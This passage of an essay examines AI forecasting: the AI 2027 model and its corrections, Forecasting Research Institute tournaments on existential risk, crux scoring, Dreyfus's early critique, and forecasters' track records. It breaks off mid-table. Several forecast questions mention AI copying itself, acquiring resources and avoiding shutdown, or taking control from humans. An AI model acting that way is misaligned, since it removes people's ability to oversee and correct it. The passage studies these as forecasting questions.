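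The new date depends heavily on METR's central estimate. METR credited AI with 80% of a doubling in speed, which on a logarithmic scale is a factor of roughly 1.7. The same calculation using METR's lower figure of 1.4, which includes other companies' models, gives only about 1.3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, found that many people reconsidered their forecasts after the report, but many others remained sceptical.

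The model needed titotal's correction regardless of how it changed the forecast dates, because the bug had researchers in 2022 working at 0.6 times their unaided speed. The bug also exaggerated how soon AI would speed up research, yet METR's estimate suggests that the speedup did come sooner than the repaired model implied. The original may therefore have been closer on this point partly because of an error. But it was too fast for 2025, when measured progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure its authors later raised to about 75%.

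### A correction to a survey

titotal also helped to correct a forecast that did not depend on a model. In November 2025 several readers, including titotal, objected to how the Forecasting Research Institute had reported a result from its survey of AI experts. The institute had asked the experts what share of their panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. It then presented the average answer for rapid progress as the probability that the experts gave it.

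Those are different quantities. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 20% while believing that the chance of rapid progress was zero. The institute corrected its description, and the experts' answers stayed the same. People could see that the original description was wrong without waiting until 2030.

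## Whether opponents change each other's minds

Lifland accepted titotal's main correction to the *AI 2027* model because both could run the code and see the mistake. People who disagree about whether AI will destroy humanity cannot check anything so directly. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought such people together, for four months in 2022 and two in 2023, and recorded their forecasts while they tried to persuade each other. It asked mainly about catastrophes, which could happen without an intelligence explosion, but the results are relevant here because the participants disagreed partly about how quickly AI would improve once it could do AI research.

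### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, estimating the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Most forecasting tournaments reward only accuracy, so participants who know something useful may prefer not to share it. This one also rewarded people for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

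The participants exchanged millions of words, but the two groups remained far apart on AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe short of extinction, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had "materially moved the other's views". The experts and superforecasters were much closer on questions about the near future, and often agreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they were about equally accurate on those questions.

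### Why lasting disagreement is puzzling

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people's estimates of a probability must be equal if they start with the same probabilities, revise them correctly as they learn things, and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two have seen different evidence and never discuss it.

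The proof is short. Suppose it is common knowledge that Anna's estimate is *a* and Ben's is *b*.

1. Consider every situation that Anna and Ben's common knowledge leaves open.
2. Anna's private information narrows these down to a smaller group. Whichever group that is, her estimate must be *a*, or it would not be common knowledge that it is. Her average over all the situations is therefore also *a*.
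3. By the same reasoning, Ben's average over all the situations is *b*.
4. They started with the same probabilities and are averaging over the same situations, so *a* equals *b*.

For example, Anna and Ben might both start by giving a catastrophe a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. Anna sees evidence that triples the odds, so her estimate rises to 25%. Ben sees separate evidence that cuts the odds to a third, so his falls to about 3.6%. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so both return to 10%. In 1982 the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that two such people who keep announcing their revised estimates will eventually agree, provided there are only finitely many things they could have learned.

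Real people may fail to agree because they start with different probabilities, or because they doubt that the other person reasons well. Aumann's theorem does not show which of them is right. Karger and colleagues think a lack of feedback also matters. They suggest that people look harder for confirming evidence when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was about AI in the long run.

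Readers offered simpler explanations. Some suspected that many participants had never properly considered the case for AI risk, since AI was only one of many subjects in the tournament. Others thought the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. One participant, Peter McCluskey, admitted that he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent advances in AI were hype, and that he was unprepared to argue with them.

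### Eight weeks on one question

The institute tested these explanations in April and May 2023 with a smaller adversarial collaboration that dealt only with AI, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The organisers recruited eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other specialists whom the organisers expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

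The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years. Participants argued on an online forum and had a one-to-one video call with an opponent every two weeks. On each call, they had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and could question experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

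| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| At the end | 0.12% | 20% |

Most of the concerned group's five-point fall probably had little to do with the sceptics. Six of the eleven lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that seems to have come from research or discussion, which was a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

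The concerned group's median odds started at about 330 times the sceptics' and finished at about 210 times. Two people with the same prior probabilities would need private evidence of enormously different strength to end up this far apart. These participants had spent weeks reading each other's arguments, so they more likely had different priors or distrusted each other's reasoning.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement:

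- The two groups had not engaged seriously or did not understand each other.
- They expected different things to happen by 2030.
- They expected different things to happen in the longer run.
- They disagreed about broader matters, such as what kinds of evidence to trust.

Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason. At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, and the concerned group described the sceptics' case much as the sceptics did. Both groups said that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical. The sceptics also gave a good account of their opponents' case, but a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that they had left out the claim that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The omission is notable because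 that claim is the reverse of the sceptics' own main argument. People may also be able to summarise an argument without understanding why anyone finds it convincing.

### What a crux is worth

If the groups disagreed because they expected different things by 2030, some event before then ought to bring them closer together. The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the best 33 into questions that participants spent about ten minutes on, and four into questions that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how it would change their forecast of catastrophe.

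Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and gives a 30% chance that a certain warning sign will appear by 2030. If the sign appeared, they would raise their estimate to 27%. They must then be willing to lower it to 17% if it did not appear, because today's estimate has to equal the average of the two possible later ones:

0.3 × 27% + 0.7 × 17% = 20%

If the person would stay at 20% if the sign did not appear, their estimate today should already be about 22%. Many people say what would make them more worried about AI but not what would make them less worried, and both are needed for this calculation.

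A good crux has to be reasonably likely and also make a large difference. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each one by how much uncertainty the answer would remove on average. For a probability *p*, they measured uncertainty as

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

This measure of uncertainty is zero for someone who is certain and highest for someone at 50%. Using logarithms to base 10, the person in the example has an uncertainty of about 0.2173 now and would average 0.2146 after learning whether the sign appeared. The crux could move the forecast by seven percentage points, but it removes only about 1.3% of the person's uncertainty on average, so it may be worth very little. A crystal ball that showed whether the catastrophe would happen would remove 100%.

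By this measure, the best crux for the median concerned participant removed about 5% of their uncertainty, and the best for the median sceptic removed almost 10%. The best crux differed between people. The sceptics could not expect large changes in any case, because someone with a forecast of 0.1% who thought they had more than a one-in-ten chance of later reaching 1% would be contradicting that forecast.

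The researchers separately calculated how much each crux would narrow the gap between the groups. The crux that would narrow it most was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. They illustrated this with two participants under the aliases Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was concerned.

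| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds it | 0.22% | 30.5% | About 30 points |
| If METR does not find it | 0.196% | 19.4% | About 19 points |

Blake and Yael would move in the same direction rather than meet in the middle. The gap between them would narrow only if METR did not find these abilities, because Yael would then be less worried. The researchers combined the two people's probabilities for the finding into one of about 22%, and calculated that the gap would shrink on average by about 5%, or roughly one percentage point.

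Even this small gain depends on combining the two probabilities. Yael's possible estimates, weighted by Yael's own 31.5%, still average 22.9%, so Yael has no reason to expect the gap to shrink. The gap shrinks on average only if the finding is less likely than Yael thinks, so the two people would not both accept the 5% as a forecast.

Each group's best crux was whether people like them would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most from finding in 2030 that the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The concerned group would learn most from finding that at least three of five named AI safety researchers had halved their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. The median sceptic gave no weight to what those researchers thought. Relying on like-minded people may be sensible, because a person whose reasoning you trust probably has a good reason for changing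 their mind. But it also shows why Aumann's conditions failed, since neither group treated the other's estimates as good evidence.

One of the few cruxes that would narrow the gap was whether the computing power needed to match the best AI in a major field would fall a hundredfold within a single month before 2030. This would be close to an intelligence explosion, and participants saw it as a sign that AI had learned to improve itself. The median sceptic gave it a 2% chance and the median concerned participant about 15%. If it happened, the sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would triple, but only to 0.3%. Whether American economic growth would average 4%, or whether the government would require companies to test AI systems, made no difference to the median person in either group.

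People may be unable to say in advance what would change their minds. Concerned participants at first said that two incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people would raise their median estimate of catastrophe to 37%. After they spent about an hour on a similar question, their median answer was 17%, lower than their estimate before the incidents. The concerned group also expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet three members lowered theirs during the project because of the political response to AI. Kahneman had found that scientists were little better at predicting their own reactions.

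The institute kept looking for better questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 more questions. But there is a limit to how much of a dispute like this one crux can settle. If a single question about the near future could settle most of it, people who disagreed this strongly would probably already have found that question.

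### Distant futures and broader beliefs

The two groups sounded much less opposed when the researchers asked about longer periods and about harms other than extinction.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100? | 90% | 88% |
| Will the world economy grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070? | 2% | 43% |
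| Will AI kill more than 60% of people within five years at some time before 2100? | 1% | 32% |
| Will AI do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years? | 30% | 40% |
| When will AI replace humans as the main force shaping the future? | 2450 | 2045 |

Most of the sceptics expected extremely capable AI this century but doubted that it would soon take control. Their reasons were that the last few per cent of important tasks might be the hardest to automate, robots might improve more slowly than software, and AI might run out of useful training data. The median sceptic also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, because of its cost or because they decided against it. The concerned group put this at 4%. Its members mostly expected that once AI matched humans, it would speed up AI research and soon surpass them.

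The agreement about the next thousand years is less impressive than it looks. "Severe harm" included a large fall in people's well-being, as well as extinction or the loss of half the population. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, whereas the sceptics spread it over the following centuries. Participants often described their long-range forecasts as very speculative. Still, the result shows that many of the sceptics were not complacent, and one said that "a 1% risk is a high risk".

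The groups also disagreed about what economic growth above 15% would mean for the risk of catastrophe. Of the 22 participants, ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four expected no effect. Some saw such growth as evidence of dangerously powerful AI, others as evidence that people had controlled it. Forecasters who bet on explosive growth, as Moll and MacAskill did, might therefore agree on the result and still disagree about whether it was good news.

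Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that the groups disagreed most deeply about how to reason about anything unprecedented. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans had wiped out many less intelligent species. Both groups thought that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics applied this to the claim that AI would kill everyone, and the concerned group to the claim that people would survive alongside much more intelligent machines.

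One of the concerned participants attributed this to which outcome people treat as the default. The sceptics listed everything that had to go wrong and multiplied the probabilities, while the concerned group did the same with everything that had to go right. The two groups could therefore agree about how uncertain each step was and still reach opposite forecasts. If each list has four steps, each with a 60% chance, the sceptics' method gives a 13% chance of disaster and the concerned group's gives 87%.

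Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about which group had come out of the project better. One suggested that the concerned group relied on theory only because it was predicting something new, for which there could be little historical evidence. Another replied that an argument is probably not good enough if it does not persuade smart people with good forecasting records. This reader added that AI safety researchers have more at stake, since they would be among the most important people in history if they were right. These are reasonable arguments for giving weight to the sceptics, but the superforecasters had earned their records on short-range questions, where their habit of expecting slow change works best.

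The project was small, and its organisers chose people for their strong disagreement, so it does not show how often argument changes minds in general. It also had no comparison group that read the same material without meeting an opponent. Unlike the forecasters, who could only argue, the academics whom Isch and colleagues surveyed had run experiments together. These academics were more likely to report that somebody had changed their beliefs, and some said that a joint study had shown when each side's intuition was correct.

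### *AI 2027* and AI as a normal technology

In April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expected AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet had. Their main argument is that after a technology is invented, companies still need time to adopt it. A company has to find out whether it can trust AI with a task, connect it to its other systems and reorganise the work around it. Similarly, factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their factories.

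An AI company can immediately use its newest model in its own research, so slow adoption by other industries would not by itself prevent an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore also argue that AI cannot learn to do everything people do if it learns only in a laboratory. It would need feedback from real use, which takes time to gather however fast the AI thinks. On this view, better AI designs would not remove the obstacles outside the laboratory.

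The two sides would find it hard to compromise. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen expect fairly ordinary progress until AI can do all of AI research, and then very rapid progress to something more important than any earlier technology. On their view, a halfway stage would not last long. Narayanan and Kapoor say their view would have failed if AI that can do virtually everything people can do came into use within a decade. Anyone who forecasts a midpoint between the two has to explain what would speed AI up that far and then keep it there.

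The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the two sides together after talking with them at the Curve and elsewhere. He, Larsen and Kapoor also attended a two-day workshop in July 2025, where they looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Christiano and Yudkowsky had run into the same difficulty four years earlier. That November, Carlini and the two sides published a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They used "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They agreed on eleven points, including these:

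- AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, but strong AGI in the next decade would not be normal at all.
- AI may soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, yet still fail at simple jobs such as booking a flight in 2029.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.
- Researchers have not solved the problem of making AI do what people want, so nobody should let current systems control anything critical.
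- Companies should be open about their AI and let independent auditors examine it.
- Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect an intelligence explosion, but they could support this policy because openness about AI would be useful even without one. The two sides also cleared up some confusion by defining "strong AGI," a term that people had used in several senses.

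The two sides did not resolve their main dispute. Kokotajlo and his colleagues still expected automated research to set off an intelligence explosion, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to run into obstacles such as a shortage of real-world data. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought people would outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next fifty years. They considered high benchmark scores poor evidence that AI could do a job, whereas the *AI 2027* team took some scores seriously as signs that AI research would soon be automated. Both sides said they were working on measurements that might show early which future was coming.

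A reader asked about an intermediate case in which AI did 60–70% of AI research work but people still had to supply the important ideas. If AI did 70% of that work instantly, research would go about 3.3 times as fast. Both sides had agreed that partial automation would speed up research, "but not dramatically so". They did not say how large a speed-up would count as dramatic, so the doubling that METR later estimated at Anthropic does not clearly favour either side.

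Neither side showed much sign of having persuaded the other. The *AI 2027* team had moved its dates later since April, but attributed the change to events and improvements to its model. Both sides had agreed that strong AGI was unlikely before 2029, but a year later the team had brought its dates so far forward that at least some of its members could probably no longer have agreed. Narayanan and Kapoor did concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

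### An audience at Harvard

People who have not yet taken a side seem easier to persuade. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, then took questions and objections from Greg Kestin, a member of Harvard's physics department, for about 35 minutes and questions from the audience for about 13. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked attendees beforehand and afterwards how likely AI was to cause extinction or something similarly bad if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

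Kestin and Soares matched the two answers given by 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended. This let them count how many individuals changed their estimates, which the organisers of the Munk Debate could not do. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer.

| How much they had heard about the subject before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
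|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers most likely moved more because they heard more that was new to them. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers did not simply have further to go. Well-informed people have no reason to change their estimates again when they hear familiar arguments, so keeping the same estimate does not necessarily mean they are stubborn. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have responded more to the objections, but only two of the ten moved, which could easily be chance.

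Many of the sceptics in the 2023 project had a great deal to read that was probably new to them, so familiarity with the arguments cannot fully explain why they barely moved. But the contrast with the Harvard newcomers is smaller when measured in odds. The newcomers' rise from 50% to 62% increased the odds by about 60%, and the sceptics' rise from 0.10% to 0.12% increased them by 20%. The Harvard audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, whereas the project's organisers had picked the sceptics for their low estimates.

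The Harvard results do not show what Kestin's objections contributed, because nobody heard the talk without them. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, so some people may have given the answer they thought he wanted. The second survey came straight after the event, so the change may not have lasted. After about an hour spent mainly on one side's case, people were on average more confident in their estimates, and those who had known only a little about the subject gained the most confidence.

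## Whose forecasts have been right, and what that says about critics

The people who heard Soares at Harvard became more confident, but nobody will know for years whether they became more accurate. Older forecasts about AI are a better test because many of their dates have passed, and one of the most successful early forecasters was a sceptic.

### Dreyfus and the chess programs

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years computers would win the world chess championship, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics admired. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus examined such claims for RAND, an American research organisation. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited him through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there. The encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* adds that Paul Armer of RAND thought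 he was hiring an impartial critic, and delayed publication when he saw Dreyfus's dissenting report.

Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, found that early successes throughout the field led to bold predictions and then to unexpected difficulties. A chess program written by Simon and two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. That same year, another researcher wrote that hardly any expert doubted that machines would be proving interesting theorems about numbers by 1963, but machines were not doing so by then. Government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, with very poor results.

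Dreyfus also tried to explain the failures. He argued that a chess player can judge whether a piece is in danger without listing everything that might matter, while a programmer has to define danger in advance. Whether one piece is in danger depends on whether others are, so a sufficiently precise definition becomes circular. Dreyfus concluded that "the boundary is near" for digital computers. He thought they could manage rote learning and simple formal games such as draughts, but he expected little progress in chess and none in everyday activities such as understanding language, which he thought would require an entirely different kind of machine.

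Hubert Dreyfus was right to doubt Herbert Simon's prediction that a computer would be chess champion by 1967. Deep Blue did not beat Kasparov until 1997. But Dreyfus underestimated digital computers, since Deep Blue was one, as are the machines that now translate and hold conversations.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saw part of the problem early. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert 1968) describes how he arranged for Dreyfus to play a new chess program, which beat him easily. A newsletter printed the game alongside Dreyfus's remark that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been describing existing programs, not making a prediction.

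Papert's more serious complaint was that Dreyfus took the failure of one method as evidence that no method could work. He also objected that Dreyfus asked whether computers could play chess rather than how well a particular machine could play. Finally, he said Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the feeble ones of the 1950s, without considering what a machine with a million times the capacity might do. This last objection has held up best, because AI has since gained so much from computing power. Papert's claim that there was no stagnation has held up less well, since machine translation remained poor for decades.

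Dreyfus may have been half right about needing a different kind of machine. He quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who thought that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a computer whose individual parts had no easily described function. That is a fair description of a neural network. Researchers needed a different kind of program, but could run it on digital hardware.

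In *AI prediction case study 2*, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh judged that Dreyfus had been remarkably accurate, mostly for the right reasons, but had pushed his conclusions too far. They also thought people in 1965 had little reason to trust him, because he was an outsider contradicting the experts. One reader compared Dreyfus to a stopped clock. A critic who rejects every bold prediction will usually be right. Similarly, if 75% of the items in a collection belong to one category, a program that always names that category will be right 75% of the time without having learned anything.

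This is a good test of a critic, but slightly unfair to Dreyfus. He did expect progress on simple formal problems, and wrote that a chess player who could leave the calculation to a machine would be a formidable opponent. He also gave reasons that people could check. Still, it is hard to judge a forecaster from one paper, even a good one. The historian Daniel Crevier thought researchers might have acted on Dreyfus's constructive suggestions much sooner if Dreyfus had been less aggressive.

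### The 2022 tournament, three years later

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities that superforecasters and specialists had given to the results AI went on to achieve.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
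|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters much more so. The specialists had given each of the four results about two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the results were independent, together they would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But they were far from independent, because the unexpectedly rapid improvement of language models probably contributed to all of them, so they may provide little more evidence than one result would.

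The superforecasters did better than the specialists on climate technology, where progress was slower than both groups expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. The superforecasters tended to expect slow change, which made them more accurate on hydrogen but less accurate on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

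Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Predicting no change would have scored well on those questions but badly on the four about AI.

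### More recent forecasts

The writer Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the companies' hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his and other people's forecasts with what happened over the next 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen.

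Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but it passed $100 billion in July.

The largest forecasting errors were about mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd himself had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and the sceptic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

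Todd has an interest in showing that people underestimated AI, but he was open about his own mistakes. He also found that most forecasters had been right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth so far. People who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, can claim some support from that finding.

A group that took rapid progress more seriously did better on benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast AI's progress that year in a survey that Epoch AI helped to analyse. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score at the end of the year was 40.7%. They were less accurate about revenue and public opinion. They expected three leading AI companies to have annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the true figure of $30.4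 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month to track how their opinions change. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first time it repeated a question, which asked panellists to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

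The Forecasting Research Institute reported in June 2026 that the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, while the superforecasters' had risen from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them roughly halved. Both groups had watched AI improve for nine months, so the narrower gap does not mean that the experts persuaded the superforecasters. Of all participants, 74% stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

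The median expert on the panel expected AGI by 2050. The institute defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at almost all non-physical work. The *AI 2027* forecasters, who define AGI a little differently, now expect it much sooner. The experts answered before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, so their next answers may be quite different.

Superforecasters sometimes rate AI risks higher than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62%.

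### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests largely on "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post he wrote in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He predicted that programs that complete text would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves as they reasoned, then act as agents. He also expected AI assistants to be everywhere by 2026, and forecast that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Nardo (2026) judges all of this roughly right in *Forecasting alpha is running out*.

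Some of his errors were expecting events later than they happened. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to first beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Astral Codex Ten points out that both happened in late 2022. His other errors were mostly about politics and culture. He expected a flood of AI propaganda, more success in changing people's political views, and an internet divided into separate ideological systems.

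Nardo sees the same pattern in *AI 2027*, which predicted that China would bring its leading AI developers together by mid-2026. Those developers still compete independently. Forecasters can extend a graph of computing power, but they have no similar graph for what a government will do. This seriously limits forecasts of an intelligence explosion, because governments might slow one down or stop it. *AI 2027* allows for this by giving dates that assume nobody deliberately slows development.

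In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo scored the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that progress overall was at about 65% of the predicted pace, but results varied widely between predictions. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, AI scored 74.5% by the middle of the year, below the predicted 85%. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions were about computing power, so they averaged by category to get the 65% figure. A simple average of all fifteen would have given 75%.

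The worst result was for how much AI speeds up AI research, the measure most relevant to an intelligence explosion, which had advanced at only 17% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland explained in comments on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario. Suppose a hiker is expected to climb from 1,000 metres to 1,500 in a day, but starts at 600 metres and reaches 1,085. The hiker has climbed 485 metres, nearly as much as predicted, but is only 85 metres above the predicted starting point, which is 17% of the predicted climb.

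The explanation is reasonable, but it means they were wrong about how much AI was already helping researchers when they wrote the scenario. A year later they still had little evidence. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project was trying to reconcile a METR study in which AI made programmers 4% to 20% faster with a survey of Anthropic's staff in which the average estimate was a fourfold speed-up. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it. After METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the estimated speed-up had gone from far behind the scenario to ahead of it within nine months. The change came largely from new evidence about the speed-up, which nobody can observe directly.

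### When an inaccurate critic helps

A critic can be wrong and still improve a group's forecast. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 60, a proponent says 80, and a critic says 30. Their average is 55, which has a squared error of 25, compared with 400 for the proponent alone and 900 for the critic alone.

Now suppose the proponent says 10 and the critic still says 30. The average is 20, with a squared error of 1,600, and anyone who listened only to the critic would have done better, with 900. For any two forecasts *a* and *b* of a true value *t*,

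((*a* + *b*)/2 − *t*)² = ((*a* − *t*)² + (*b* − *t*)²)/2 − ((*a* − *b*)/2)²

The squared error of the averaged forecast equals the mean of the two forecasts' squared errors minus an amount that grows with their disagreement. This is 650 − 625 in the first example and 1,700 − 100 in the second. The averaged forecast's squared error is therefore never larger than that mean. But the averaged forecast beats the better of the two only if their errors are in opposite directions and the larger error is less than three times the smaller.

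A critic can be much less accurate than the proponent and still improve the average of their two answers. If the truth is 60 and the proponent says 80, any critic who answers between 0 and 80 brings the average closer to the truth. A critic who says 5 is off by 55, almost three times the proponent's error of 20, but the average of 42.5 is off by only 17.5.

Recent forecasts of AI have often resembled the second example. Nearly everyone's forecast for FrontierMath was too low, so averaging Todd's 32% with more sceptical forecasts would have made it worse. Todd says that many of his early forecasts were similar compromises, halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one since, and that progress stayed on the faster trend. The heads of AI companies and the superforecasters erred in opposite directions, but Todd thinks the executives were only slightly too optimistic and the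 superforecasters far too cautious. If he is right, averaging the two would have produced a worse forecast than the executives' own.

Averaging worked much better in the 2022 tournament as a whole, where the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's because many individual errors cancelled out. Critics therefore improve an average most when their mistakes have different causes from everyone else's. A sceptic who distrusts benchmarks may improve it more than one who reads the same graphs as the proponents and makes a slightly lower forecast.

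Some critics do not give a number that can be averaged with other forecasts. Simon said that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, and Dreyfus thought that a digital computer might never get there. It took forty years, but averaging their two views could not have produced that figure. titotal also gave no rival date for the superhuman coder, but improved the *AI 2027* model by finding a bug in it.

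### What a record on benchmarks shows

If proponents have forecast benchmarks better than sceptics, it is natural to trust them more about an intelligence explosion. They deserve some extra trust, but less than the record might suggest. Imagine someone who considers three possibilities:

| What might happen | Probability at first | Chance of rapid progress on benchmarks | Probability after seeing rapid progress |
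|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress, then an explosion | 10% | 90% | 19% |
| Rapid progress but no explosion | 30% | 90% | 56% |
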